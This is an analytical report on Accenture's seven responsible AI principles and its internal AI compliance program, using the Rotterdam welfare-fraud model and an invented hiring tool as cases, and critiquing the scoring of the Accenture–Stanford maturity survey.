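# Accenture's responsible AI principles and governance framework

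## The seven principles and what they ask for

Accenture is a consulting and technology services company that advises companies and governments, builds and runs computer systems for them, and now installs a good deal of AI for them. According to its *Fact Sheet*, Accenture served more than 9,000 clients and took in $74.2 billion in the fiscal year that ended in August 2026, when it had about 814,000 employees. Accenture uses "responsible AI" to mean taking deliberate steps to design, deploy and use AI so that it creates value and trust while limiting the risks.

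Accenture has two reasons to publish rules about AI. Its staff need to know what they may do with the technology, and the rules can serve as an example for clients who worry about the same risks and buy its help with AI. When Accenture named Arnab Chakraborty its first chief responsible AI officer in May 2024, chief executive Julie Sweet said the company could use its own practice as an example for clients, and the announcement listed the risk assessments, testing and monitoring that clients could buy (Accenture, 2024). Accenture booked $5.9 billion of new generative AI work in fiscal 2025, out of $80.6 billion in total new bookings. In March 2026 it expected to more than double its work with newer AI and data partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026). This commercial interest doesn't make the rules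 insincere, but most of the public information about them comes from Accenture itself.

Accenture says it first wrote commitments on AI into its Code of Business Ethics in 2017. In 2022 it introduced a company-wide compliance program of rules, reviews, training and monitoring for its own AI. Chakraborty's appointment followed in 2024.

Accenture's *Code of Business Ethics* (2025) binds every director, officer and employee, as well as suppliers and agents when they act for the company. Breaching it can lead to dismissal. In the Code's one paragraph on deploying AI, Accenture takes responsibility for the governance, design, monitoring and performance of the AI it deploys. It promises to keep a human at the center of the processes around those systems, to make the systems "secure, auditable, transparent and explainable", and to have a governance framework that allows their decisions "to be seen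 as honest and fair". That last standard is odd because people can see an unfair decision as fair, and the Code contains no test for whether a decision is fair or is seen as fair.

The paragraph covers only AI that Accenture deploys "in our organization". A more general passage just before it, on data and new technologies, also covers client work, but requires little beyond obeying the law, protecting the data and addressing ethical questions as they arise. On October 20, 2025, Accenture amended the section containing both passages, according to *Integrity in Action*, its web page on the Code.

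### The list

The seven principles apply more widely than the Code's paragraph. Accenture says it bases its compliance program on them and applies them to its internal AI systems and its work with clients, partners and suppliers. Each principle is one or two short sentences. As of September 2026, the wording had not changed since 2024. In the table below, the middle column paraphrases Accenture's text, and the right-hand column is an inference from it.

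| Principle | What Accenture asks for | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Human by design | Understand how AI affects people; identify and manage those effects | Whether a record of the effects exists, in whatever form |
| Fairness | Models that treat all groups equitably; action against bias | Nothing definite: this is an aim |
| Transparency, explainability, accuracy | Disclose the use of AI; let everyone understand and evaluate its outputs and decisions | The disclosure; the rest is an aim |
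| Safety | Evaluate possible concerns; reduce harm when deploying | Whether an evaluation took place, at any depth |
| Accountability | Document how the company governs AI, with clear roles, policies and responsibilities | The documents |
| Compliance, data privacy, cybersecurity | Obey the relevant laws, secure AI against attack, protect data | Whatever the relevant law demands |
| Sustainability | Consider the effect on the planet; take steps to reduce it | Nothing definite: this is an aim |

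Disclosing the use of AI and documenting who is responsible for what are the only two items here that name an action someone clearly either did or didn't take. However, Accenture does not specify who should receive the disclosure. If a client's call center uses a chatbot that Accenture installed, the disclosure might be meant for the client, who already knows, or for the caller, who may not. Documentation is easier to verify but proves less, since a company can document roles thoroughly and still have a harmful system.

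"Understand", "evaluate" and "consider" are also actions, loosely speaking, but a two-line memo would satisfy them as well as a six-month study would. Accuracy appears in a heading, but no sentence is devoted to it. The text requires that people be able to evaluate what a system produces, but it doesn't require the output to be right or set a tolerable error rate. Compliance differs because, although it reads like an aim, the law supplies the detail that Accenture's sentence lacks.

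Accenture doesn't specify who has to act on any of the principles. Under fairness, for example, it writes that "action is needed" but not by whom. For internal systems, the compliance program can assign the job to someone. Client work is harder because a client may own the data and decide what to do with the results. Accenture can recommend a bias test but may not be able to make the client run it.

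A vague principle can still lead to a control, meaning a specific safeguard or check that puts the principle into practice. Accenture's *Sustainability* page, which covers its environmental and ethical commitments, describes a calculator built in fiscal 2025 that measures the emissions and cost of generative AI, so that staff can pick a model of suitable size and write more economical prompts. The principle doesn't set a limit on those emissions, however.

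The principles can also conflict with each other, as Accenture has pointed out. Its *Comments to National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2021), a letter to the US agency (NIST) then preparing its framework for AI risk, gives privacy and explainability as an example. Explaining a system in detail, down to its training data and type of algorithm, can expose personal information and make the model easier for an attacker to copy. Accenture asked NIST to address how organizations should weigh such trade-offs. The company's own seven principles are not ranked, so the list doesn't help an engineer who has to give up some explainability to protect privacy.

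### Equal by which measure?

Fairness is the principle where the missing detail matters most. It requires that "all models should treat all groups equitably," but different statistical checks of the same model can produce opposite results.

In an invented example, a city pays benefits to two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group 100 people are committing fraud, and in the second 200 are. A computer system catches 80% of the fraud cases in each group and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 170 people in the first group (80 guilty and 90 innocent) and 240 in the second (160 guilty and 80 innocent).

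The system has the same error rates for both groups, detecting 80% of guilty people and falsely flagging 10% of innocent people in each. However, it flags people in the second group more often, making them about 1.4 times as likely to face an investigation. The accuracy of the flags favors the second group, though, because 67% of the people flagged there are committing fraud, compared with 47% in the first.

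Better engineering would not remove the conflict between the first two measures. If a share *p* of a group is committing fraud, the system flags a share of 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.1 + 0.7*p*, which is 17% when *p* is 10% and 24% when *p* is 20%. If two groups have the same error rates but differ in *p*, their flagging rates will differ unless the system flags guilty and innocent people equally often, which would make it useless. The city could force the totals to match by flagging 240 people in the first group. But to do that while still catching 80 fraud cases, it would have to flag 160 of the 900 innocent people there, nearly 18%, while innocent people in the second group still had a 10% chance of being flagged.

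Which measure to use depends on how a flag affects a person and whether the fraud figures are reliable. If investigators have always looked harder at the second group, that may account for some of the gap between 100 and 200. Accenture's principle leaves the choice of measure open. The 2021 letter recommends "checking for equality among subgroups in the data", which also leaves open what should be equal.

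In its letter to NIST, Accenture wrote that "in practice a biased model can be used fairly" and that an unbiased one can be used unethically. It added that refusing a biased model might even be unethical if the only alternative performs worse. It concluded that guidelines have to cover the model, the application around it, the business process around the application and the wider setting. This is a better account of fairness than the one in the seven principles, where the sentence about equitable treatment is only about models. For example, a city that used uneven flags to offer people help with their paperwork might do no harm, but it could do a lot of harm with perfectly even flags if it cut off benefits without a hearing.

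### The Rotterdam welfare model

A machine learning model built with Accenture's help shows what is at stake in these choices. The Dutch city of Rotterdam, which pays welfare to some 30,000 people, used it from 2017 to 2021 to pick out recipients for investigation. *Methodology*, published by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, explains that the model took in 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, neighborhood, language skills and caseworkers' opinions. It ran them through 500 decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, to produce a risk score between 0 and 1. The city ranked recipients by score and investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. Officials checked some people's bank statements and visited others at home, where they went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

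*Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a story by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED that the Pulitzer Center reprinted, reports that Rotterdam trained the model on the records of 12,707 people it had already investigated, about half of whom had broken the rules. Those records were not representative of the city. When Rotterdam investigated people at random, it found violations in only about 21% of cases. It had investigated many of the others because of anonymous tips or in sweeps of particular groups. The records covered 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have included about 880. Yet age counted more in the score than any other characteristic. The records also gave honest mistakes and deliberate fraud the same label.

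Reporters rarely get direct access to a government model, but Rotterdam released the code, the list of variables and eventually the working model in response to freedom-of-information requests. It refused to release the training data, then accidentally included it in the source code of a file of charts. Lighthouse Reports ran two kinds of test. In the simple one, the reporters scored the real records and compared how often different groups scored in the top 10%. In the controlled one, they made two copies of the records, changed a single characteristic (everyone a man in one copy, everyone a woman in the other) and scored both, so any difference in scores had to come from that characteristic.

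Gender had a small but real effect. With everything else held constant, the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men. Without those controls, women scored slightly higher than men in the training data, but the model flagged men slightly more often in an artificial data set that the reporters made as a cross-check. Other traits correlated with gender were partly hiding its effect.

The model had no field for ethnicity or place of birth, but it had about 20 variables on language, which in Rotterdam is closely tied to where a person's family comes from. When the reporters set everyone's Dutch to poor, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when they set it to good. It was also almost twice as likely to flag people who had not passed the city's language requirement as people who had. Disadvantages added up, so the model was more than five times as likely to flag a made-up migrant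 mother as a made-up single Dutch man.

How bad that is depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports could compare flagging rates but not error rates, because Rotterdam would not release the data showing which people in the training set had actually broken the rules. In terms of the invented example, it had the 170 and the 240 but could not find the 80% and the 10%. The reporters acknowledge this and add that even a true difference in recorded fraud might only reflect where earlier investigators had looked. Their results show that the model flagged some groups more often, but not whether it was also wrong about those groups more often. The model also performed poorly overall. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% better than picking people at random, and the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, shown its performance curve, called it "essentially random guessing".

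Rotterdam did not dispute the findings of bias and said its own tests had pointed the same way. The municipal audit office had already warned of the danger in 2021. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* ("colored technology") found that using low literacy as a variable could bias the results, that the city had organized responsibility for the algorithm badly, and that nobody could trace which ethical choices the city had made. The city changed the selection of variables four times before it suspended the model in 2021. According to the Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, Rotterdam tried to develop a better version but stopped when it could not rule out bias. The English version of the entry also says the algorithm does not process age, which is hard to reconcile with the city's own evaluations, where age ranks first.

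An independent committee later tried to settle which variables such a model may use. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an advisory report for the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit, the committee accepted age and missed appointments but rejected gender, postcode, low literacy and number of children. It also judged the type of algorithm that Rotterdam used too complex to explain to the people the algorithm selected. The reporters had treated age as a source of bias against the young, yet both they and the committee could say that they wanted equitable treatment. The committee said it would allow more variables if the city used its checks to help people correct their claims rather than to catch them out, which is very close to Accenture's remark to NIST that how a model is used matters as well as the model itself.

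*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that a close examination of the categories in the model would have revealed the biases before the city switched it on. "Human by design", taken seriously, would call for that kind of examination.

Accenture's share of the blame is harder to determine. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes Rotterdam's model as built "with the help of" the company, while the story with WIRED says Accenture built it. In 2017 the company promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" and "a fair distribution of welfare". The city took over development in 2018. In response to the findings, an Accenture spokesperson said the company had "delivered a startup model and transitioned it to the city" when its contract ended that year (quoted in the Pulitzer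 Center reprint). The handover matters because Rotterdam retrained the model every year, and the reporters tested a version from 2020–21. But 70% of that version's variables were the same as in the 2017–18 version, which suggests that much of the original design survived. The reporters measured the gaps between groups in the city's later model, and Accenture's version may have had larger or smaller ones.

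The case also cannot show whether the compliance program works, because the failure dates from 2017 and the program began in 2022, after Rotterdam had suspended the model. But it does raise doubts about the wording of the principles. The 2017 phrase "unbiased citizen outcomes" was about as specific as today's "treat all groups equitably", and an engineer could not have worked out from either one whether to compare flagging rates or error rates, or whether to drop the language variables. Accenture says that the principles apply to its work with clients, but it does not say whether they still apply after it hands a system over, and Rotterdam ran its model for about three years after Accenture left.

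## How Accenture says it governs its own AI

The compliance program is supposed to determine who has to act on the seven principles for AI inside the company. Accenture describes the program in a web case study, in *From compliance to confidence* (a 2024 report written mainly for clients), and in *We anchor sustainability in business fundamentals* (the web page that also covers the emissions calculator). All three descriptions are short, and Accenture has not published the program's rules.

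### Who decides

The chief executive and the general counsel sponsor the program, and the chief responsible AI officer oversees it. Accenture also says that the chief technology officer, the chief responsible AI officer, the general counsel and the head of data and AI "oversee" a steering committee, but it is unclear whether they are its members or supervise it. A team from legal, security, IT, procurement, human resources and other departments designed and leads the program.

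Julie Sweet was still chief executive on October 1, 2026, according to Fairfield (2026), in *Accenture CEO*. The general counsel is Joel Unruch, according to Accenture's *Joel Unruch*. Lan Guan is chief AI and data officer, according to Accenture's *Lan Guan*, which is the closest match to the "Data and AI Lead" of 2024. The chief technology officer has changed since the 2024 report. Marc Warner took the post on March 16, 2026, when Accenture (2026) announced that it had finished buying Faculty, the British AI company he co-founded. Judging by their titles, Warner and Guan presumably took on the committee duties that went with their posts. Arnab Chakraborty was still chief responsible AI officer in December 2025, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Accenture exec gets real on transformation*.

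Chakraborty has duties besides compliance. In an interview with HFS Research soon after his appointment, he said his role sat within Accenture's data and AI practice, which does AI work for clients. MWC Barcelona's speaker biography, *Arnab Chakraborty*, adds that he deals with clients' top executives and is co-chief executive of a joint venture with the Australian telecom company Telstra. Guan also advises clients. Of the four executives who oversee the steering committee, only the general counsel is clearly not involved in building and selling AI.

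There is a decent argument for this arrangement, since lawyers would miss a lot without engineers, but it creates a conflict of interest. If Accenture sells a hiring tool to clients, the person who should be willing to reject that tool for internal use works in the practice that profits from it. Banks usually deal with this by assigning people who did not build a model to check it. In its 2021 letter to NIST, Accenture cited financial services as an industry with well-developed risk processes. Accenture doesn't say who can refuse a use case in its own program, or whose decision stands when the chief responsible AI officer and the head of a business disagree.

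Accenture says the Audit Committee of its board of directors receives a report on AI risks and the compliance program at least once a year and regularly updates the full board. Cybersecurity gets more attention. The committee hears about it at least twice a year, its quarterly risk updates include security, and the company has a procedure for taking serious incidents to the board. Accenture describes no such procedure for AI. The gap may be smaller in practice, because recent cybersecurity reports have covered AI security. An AI failure that leaked data would also presumably count as a security incident, though one that led to unfair treatment of job applicants might not.

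Ryan Whelan, Accenture's head of cyber intelligence, says in *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer* (Alspach, 2026) that boards should ask whether someone examines the risk of new AI systems every day and regularly talks to the board about it. Accenture has an executive with roughly that job, but whether its board hears from him often enough depends on how far the company exceeds its minimum of one report a year.

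### The four elements

The program starts with governance and principles. Accenture says it made its leaders aware of the issue, set up the structure described above and adopted principles, a policy and standards. That work should produce written policies, a list of who is responsible for what, and minutes of the committee's decisions. The public can see the principles and the job titles but not the policies or standards. Those would be more informative, because the principles are too brief to include detail an engineer can follow. For example, if Accenture has decided whether fairness means equal flagging rates or equal error rates, the decision should be in a standard.

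To manage risk, Accenture next made a preliminary assessment, reviewed the relevant laws and how regulators enforce them, and then created a two-stage process. The first stage screens use cases and sorts them into lower and higher risk. The second assesses the higher-risk ones and sets measures to reduce the risk. Accenture says this approach is consistent with the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that puts stricter duties on uses it classes as high-risk. The company also says it spent a lot of time at the start defining its own higher-risk uses. The process should produce an inventory of use cases, the screening answers, and an assessment of each higher-risk case listing the required changes and who will make them.

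Accenture has published only one figure about this process, and it is imprecise. The 2024 report says the company screened "thousands" of use cases over the previous year. If that means 3,000, it screened about 12 every working day, which is plausible only if most screenings are quick, as a first check should be. The figure suggests that the process runs on a large scale, but it would be the same if the screening let everything through. Accenture doesn't say how many use cases turned out to be higher-risk or what counts as one use case, so ten thousand employees drafting emails with the same chatbot could count as one or many.

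The third element covers testing, controls and purchasing. Accenture says it developed testing tools, set standards for buying AI and embedded its controls in its technology and processes. Embedding a control can make it hard to skip. Accenture gives no examples, but a purchasing system might, hypothetically, block an order for an AI product until someone enters the result of its risk screening. The purchasing standards matter because a supplier may not reveal how it trained a model. Accenture advises clients to check whether an outside product meets their own standards, keep monitoring it, and settle which party has which legal duties, but it doesn't say whether Accenture's own standards require all this. The relevant records would be test reports, suppliers' documents and a log of exceptions, none of which are public.

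The last element, monitoring, covers both the AI systems already in use and the compliance program itself. A system can get worse even while all its paperwork stays in order. Rotterdam retrained its welfare model every year, so anyone checking the 2018 version would have learned little about the 2021 version. Accenture mentions quality assurance programs and checks on use cases after deployment, but not how often it repeats the checks or what triggers a new one. It gives clients more specific advice, recommending tools that spot anomalies, feedback from users, and "drift detection", which means reviewing the data to make sure a model stays accurate over time. Monitoring should produce dated results and a record of what the company corrected, but Accenture has published neither.

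In its newest description, which covers fiscal 2025, Accenture lists six parts instead of four. Reducing risks is now separate from screening for and assessing them, and training has its own part. This mostly regroups the same material. Accenture also says there that it keeps working to improve the program as the technology changes, but it doesn't name any change it has made.

### Training

Accenture requires all employees and contractors to take annual ethics and compliance training, which now includes responsible AI. According to Accenture, 98% of its people completed the training in fiscal 2025, which leaves roughly 15,000 who did not. The completion rate also doesn't show whether people follow the training, since someone who finished it could still paste client data into a chatbot.

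People who work most directly with AI get more. The case study gives their number as 30,000, about 4% of the 774,000 employees Accenture had when it published the 2024 report. But Guan's practice alone now has nearly 80,000 AI and data experts. This suggests that the 30,000 figure is out of date. It doesn't prove that anyone has missed out, because the two figures have different dates and many data specialists may never build or install an AI system. In October 2026 Sweet said that AI was "now embedded across all of our work". If so, it is getting hard to separate the employees who work directly with AI from those who don't.

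### From four pillars to five priorities

Accenture had most of this scheme before the program existed. In the 2021 letter, it described a "Responsible AI framework" with four pillars and recommended a "risk triage" to separate low-risk uses of AI from high-risk ones, with a different process for each. The 2024 report recommended five priorities to clients. The table compares the three versions in wording that follows Accenture's, but the matching is an inference.

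| Pillars, 2021 | The program's elements | Priorities for clients, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and governance | Establish AI governance | Establish AI governance and principles |
| Risk, policy and control | Conduct AI risk assessment | Conduct AI risk assessments |
| Technology and enablers | Enable systematic testing | Systemic enablement for testing |
| No separate pillar | Ongoing monitoring and compliance | Ongoing monitoring and compliance |
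| Culture and training | Training, inside the testing element | Workforce impact, sustainability, privacy, security |

The biggest change is that monitoring is now listed separately. The 2021 letter recommended watching for bias after deployment and logging events automatically, but only as items in longer lists. The fifth priority combines reskilling workers, carbon emissions and plans for responding to cyberattacks, which are related mainly in that other departments already handle them.

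The letter is also the only place where Accenture has published any screening questions. The two samples it gives are how large the affected audience might be and how long the effects on end users would last. Both are sensible, but neither covers how severe the effects are. A system that wrongly cut off disability payments for 50 people would look low-risk on the first question and, if the city fixed the error within a month, fairly low-risk on the second. Since these were only samples, the full list may have covered severity. Accenture has not published the questions it uses today.

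Accenture now sells clients a very similar program. The 2024 report describes a multinational consumer healthcare company that had no inventory of its high-risk AI applications and nobody in a dedicated responsible AI role. Accenture helped it draft principles and policies and propose a structure for running them. The company's AI applications went through risk screening, and the higher-risk ones then went through a risk assessment. According to the report, the client is now "confident in its AI usage", but Accenture has an interest in presenting its work as successful, and the report gives no count of what the screening found.

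Accenture also gives clients more detail about how to govern AI than it gives about its own program. It advises them to set up an office with full-time staff, some of whom monitor risks in real time from a "control tower" while others look for risks further off. For risk assessments, it recommends stress tests and failure mode analysis, which lists the ways a system could fail and the effects of each failure. Accenture may well do all of this internally, but its accounts of its own program don't mention a control tower, the size of the team or the methods its assessors use.

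### A tool that ranks job applicants

In this invented example, Accenture's human resources department wants to buy a tool that ranks applications for entry-level jobs so that recruiters can start with the most promising. The middle column of the table lists what Accenture says it does, and the right-hand column is an inference about what that would mean here.

| Step | Stated by Accenture | Inferred for the hiring tool |
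|---|---|---|
| Entry | It screens use cases across the company | HR describes the tool and its purpose before buying it |
| Risk screening | It defines higher-risk uses in accordance with the EU AI Act | The tool counts as higher-risk |
| Risk assessment | It assesses higher-risk uses in detail and reduces the risks | Reviewers ask what data the tool learned from and who makes the final decision |
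| Purchase | It has standards for buying AI | The supplier hands over test results and promises to report changes |
| Testing | It has testing tools and built-in controls | Reviewers compare how often the tool shortlists different groups |
| Release | It discloses AI use and keeps a human at the center | Applicants get a notice, and recruiters also read some low-ranked applications |
| Monitoring | It checks use cases after deployment | HR repeats the test at intervals and after every update |
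| Board | The Audit Committee gets a report at least once a year | The tool appears only as part of a total, if at all |

The tool would probably count as higher-risk. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, and the 2021 letter named employment among the critical processes where AI could threaten people's rights. The letter's sample questions also suggest a higher risk, since the tool would affect thousands of applicants and losing a first job can hold someone back for years.

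The missing detail is a particular problem for testing. Suppose the reviewers run the tool on 1,000 old applications, 600 from men and 400 from women, and have it shortlist 200 people. It picks 150 men (25%) and 50 women (12.5%), so women are shortlisted at half the men's rate. The reviewers find that the tool marks people down for gaps in employment. They ask the supplier to remove that factor, and when they rerun the test, the tool picks 130 men (21.7%) and 70 women (17.5%). The women's rate is now 81% of the men's.

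The tool would just pass under a rule of thumb that US regulators adopted in 1978, by which a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. It would fail with a cutoff of 90%. Neither cutoff measures whether the tool picks people who turn out to be good at the job. If Accenture tests at all, it must have some way of settling such cases, but it has not published a threshold or said who may accept a result that misses one.

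Accenture describes one channel that a rejected applicant could use to object, an ethics helpline open to outsiders. Accenture says it investigates every concern raised there. But applicants wouldn't think to complain about being ranked by software unless they knew it had happened, so the helpline's usefulness to them depends largely on whether the disclosure in the "release" row reaches them or only the recruiters.

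The hiring tool does only one thing, which makes it easier to screen. An AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, might read applications, email candidates, book interviews and send rejections. The program screens use cases, and with an agent it is less obvious where one use case ends and the next begins. If HR got approval for an agent to schedule interviews and a manager then asked it to weed out weak candidates, the agent would be doing something the original screening didn't cover.

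Accenture's descriptions of the program, including the one for fiscal 2025, contain nothing specific to agents. The 2024 report mentions them in passing, saying that monitoring becomes "an imperative" when companies deploy agents that act and decide autonomously. Whelan's August 2026 advice also covers agents, but it was about what other companies should do. Accenture may have internal rules on which systems an agent can reach and when it has to stop and ask a person, but an outsider can't tell whether it does.

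### What Accenture keeps private

The three descriptions of the program leave out most of what a skeptical reader would want. They don't give the threshold between lower and higher risk, or say how many use cases Accenture refused or changed. They include no incident counts, test results or findings from an audit of the program. Accenture's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) has a separate item on cybersecurity, which US securities rules require, but none on AI governance. The passage on responsible AI mentions no outside review, but Accenture is more open about some of its other programs. It says that outside lawyers have been reviewing how well its anticorruption program works, and that the standards body BSI gave its cybersecurity the top rating on a NIST scale.

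Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Accenture works for thousands of companies that compete with each other, and a list of use cases could reveal what a client is about to launch. Detailed test results would show attackers where a system is weak, and Accenture made a similar point to NIST about explaining models too fully. Exact thresholds would help employees describe a project so that it falls just below them. Publishing incidents would also make a company that looks hard for failures seem worse than one that doesn't, because it will find more of them.

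These are good reasons to keep individual assessments private, but they don't justify withholding totals. Accenture could publish how many use cases it screened in a year, and how many were higher-risk, changed or refused, without exposing a client or helping an attacker. It already does something similar for its own staff, who can see yearly percentages for the kinds of misconduct the company investigated and the outcomes of those cases. The totals would be hard to interpret at first, because zero refusals could mean either that the screening is ineffective or that employees already avoid proposing bad ideas. After three or four years, though, readers could at least see whether the screening had stopped any use cases.

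Accenture also has more reason to publish than most companies, because it sells this kind of program to others. It is moving into evaluating other companies' AI too. Accenture and Anthropic plan to invest $2 billion in evaluating AI models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). Clients choosing an evaluator might want to know what Accenture found when it examined itself.

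In November 2026, Cawley (2026) reported in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* a claim that a major Accenture research paper contained as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies. If the claim is right, the compliance program may have missed a misuse of AI, or it may never have covered the drafting of research papers. An outsider can't currently tell which, because Accenture hasn't published which uses of AI the program treats as too minor to need screening.

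## The maturity scale and the survey behind it

Accenture hasn't published test results for its compliance program, but its 2024 report for clients sets out four stages of responsible AI maturity and uses the company as the example of the third, "practice". The scale came out of work with Stanford University, and *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) presents a more technical version. Four of the paper's seven authors worked at Accenture and three at Stanford.

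Both versions give a company two scores from 0 to 100. Organizational maturity measures how developed its AI governance processes are, and operational maturity measures how many concrete safeguards it has fully in place. The paper sorts the scores into five levels instead of four stages. The table matches stages to levels by inference.

| Accenture's stage | What the company has done | Accenture's band | Closest level in the paper | Paper's band |
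|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Written principles, but applies them ad hoc | 0–25 | Initial and Assessing | 0–37.5 |
| Program | Set a strategy and designed its risk processes, which are at an early stage | 25–50 | Determined | 37.5–62.5 |
| Practice | Put risk assessment, testing and monitoring to work across the company | 50–75 | Managed | 62.5–87.5 |
| Pioneer | Looks for new risks in advance and works on them with suppliers and regulators | 75–100 | Optimized | 87.5–100 |

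The two versions use different score bands, but both place 9% of companies in the top band for organizational maturity and 0.8% for operational maturity. If both sets of bands were applied to the same scores, no company could have scored between 75 and 87.5 on either measure, which is hard to believe in a survey of 1,000.

The average organizational score, about 70 in the paper's regression results, helps show which bands are right. Accenture reports 3% of companies at the principles stage, 25% at program, 63% at practice and 9% at pioneer. With the bands in Accenture's chart, those shares would give an average of 57 if each company sat in the middle of its band, and 69.5 even if every company sat at the very top. The paper's bands give 69 with each company in the middle. Accenture therefore probably used the paper's bands, merged the two lowest levels and drew a simplified chart. A company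 that scored 80 would be a pioneer according to the chart, but the survey would have placed it one stage lower.

### Who answered

The survey took place in early 2024 and covered 1,000 companies in 22 countries, with one senior person answering for each. An outside firm recruited the respondents, who were anonymous and received an incentive.

The researchers excluded companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, companies that didn't use AI, and respondents who couldn't see how their company made decisions about responsible AI. They also excluded companies that named no AI risks and expected no AI regulation within five years. Accenture says it left companies with no responsible AI initiatives out of its analysis. Some of these filters were needed to find people who could answer the questions, but together they removed many of the companies likely to score lowest.

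Reuel and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. Respondents may have described their companies as better than they are, and executives who agree to take such a survey may differ from those who don't. Some questions had no "not applicable" option. They used anonymity and indirect questions to limit these problems, and they advise caution in applying the results to companies in general.

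According to Accenture, 69% of companies had a fully working framework for managing AI risk, but more than half had no systematic process for identifying the risks. At least 19% must therefore have claimed a fully working framework without having such a process. It is difficult to see how a company could fully manage risks that it has no regular way of finding, so some executives probably overstated how well their frameworks worked.

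For an earlier study with authors from Accenture, *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, who described unclear accountability, badly matched incentives and companies that acted mainly under outside pressure. Twenty-six interviews can't show how common these problems are, but practitioners are closer to the work than a chief executive and more likely to know when a team has skipped a check.

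### How the answers became scores

For organizational maturity, respondents chose one of five descriptions of their company in each of nine areas, such as training, purchasing and sponsorship by top management. Each answer earned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the score is the average of the nine. In monitoring, for example, a company with no process got 0, one rolling out a central plan got 50, one with a fully working system got 75, and one that also continuously looked for new risks got 100.

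The operational score is again an average, this time across the 44 safeguards listed in the survey. Each safeguard earned 100 points if the company required it for all its relevant AI systems and 0 otherwise.

Seventy-two percent of companies reached the top two stages of organizational maturity, and about 7% reached the top two stages of operational maturity. Accenture scored safeguards for generative AI separately, and 13% of companies reached the top two stages. It then averaged the three scores with equal weight into an overall index, on which 14% of companies were at the practice stage and none was a pioneer. The paper doesn't use this index, but no company in it reached the top level on both of its measures either. According to Accenture, monitoring was the weakest part of organizational maturity, and 43% of companies had yet to get their monitoring processes fully working.

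The difference between 72% and 7% probably reflects some gap between plans and practice, which is how Accenture and the paper both treat it, but the scoring rules would produce a difference even in a company whose safeguards were as far along as its processes. For example, a company with six relevant safeguards, of which two are fully in place, three are being rolled out and one is used ad hoc, gets an operational score of 33, which is level 2. If a rollout earned 75 points and ad hoc use earned 50, in the same steps as the organizational scale, the company would score 79, which is level 4.

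The strict rule is reasonable, since a bias test applied to only half of a company's hiring tools doesn't help people judged by the other half. But the 72% and the 7% were scored differently, so the gap between them doesn't measure how far companies fall short of their own plans.

### Naming fewer risks

The operational score also depends on how many risks the respondent reports. Respondents first chose which of 13 kinds of risk were relevant to their company, then answered questions only about the safeguards for those.

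A company can lower its score by naming more risks. In a hypothetical example, one company names only reliability, for which the survey lists six safeguards. It has four fully in place, so it scores 67 and reaches level 4. A second company names reliability, transparency and cybersecurity, for which the survey lists 15 safeguards (six, four and five). It has the same four reliability safeguards, plus one for transparency and two for cybersecurity. That makes seven out of 15, so it scores 47 and reaches only level 3. It would also have scored 67 if its executive had named only reliability.

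The rule sensibly keeps companies from losing points for safeguards they don't need. A factory that uses AI only to spot cracks in metal, for example, has little need to test for fairness between groups of people. But when a company doesn't name a risk, the survey can't show whether the risk is absent or the company has overlooked it. Accenture thinks companies often overlook risks. They named 4.4 on average, which Accenture considers too few. If Accenture is right, many operational scores are too high, because they leave out safeguards that the companies need and may not have.

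Reuel and colleagues found a pattern that resembles the example but is much weaker. Each additional risk a company named was associated with an operational score about 0.65 points lower (*p* = 0.034, statistically significant), or roughly three points lower for five more risks. They suggest that managing many risks at once is complex and expensive.

The scoring rule could also explain the result. If companies deal first with the risks that worry them most, each further risk they name adds a less complete set of safeguards, which lowers the average. The organizational score, which rests on the same questions however many risks a company names, showed no significant link with the number of risks. That fits the scoring explanation but doesn't rule out the authors' own, since having too many risks to handle could delay technical work more than it delays policies and committees.

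Another of the paper's findings may be backwards. The paper reports that companies more exposed to AI regulation scored lower on both measures. But the answers to the survey question about regulation were numbered from 1 for "already subject" to 4 for "no" and 5 for "unsure", and scores fell as the number rose. Unless the researchers reversed the numbering before their analysis, companies further from regulation scored lower.

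### The headline percentages

Accenture has used several small percentages to show how few companies are ready. In 2022 the figure was 6%, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *New Research from Accenture Shows Only 6% of Enterprises are Ready*. In August 2024, Accenture (2024) reported that only 2% of companies had "fully operationalized responsible AI". Together, these figures look like a decline.

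The 6%, 2% and 0.8% figures measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The 6% refers to readiness for regulation and apparently came from a study of 850 executives. The 2% refers to putting responsible AI into effect across a whole company, and Accenture gave it when announcing a responsible AI product it was launching with Amazon Web Services. The 0.8%, from the Stanford survey, is the share of companies at the top level of operational maturity. The 72% figure also appears in Accenture's *Thrive Responsible AI Infographic*, but there it comes from another survey and is the share of companies that began work on responsible AI less than two years earlier.

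Executives surveyed for the 2024 report guessed, on average, that a company's AI-related revenue would rise 18% if it became a pioneer. Accenture found no pioneers overall, so nobody could have observed this increase. The figure covers only revenue from products and services that use AI. If those made up a tenth of a company's sales, an 18% gain would raise total sales by 1.8%.

Accenture also says that spending on responsible AI "has a direct impact on maturity". Its evidence is that companies devoting more than 10% of their AI budget to responsible AI were twice as likely to be in the top two operational stages. This correlation may not be causal, because companies that already take the subject seriously would probably have both bigger budgets and better safeguards.

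### The 2025 round

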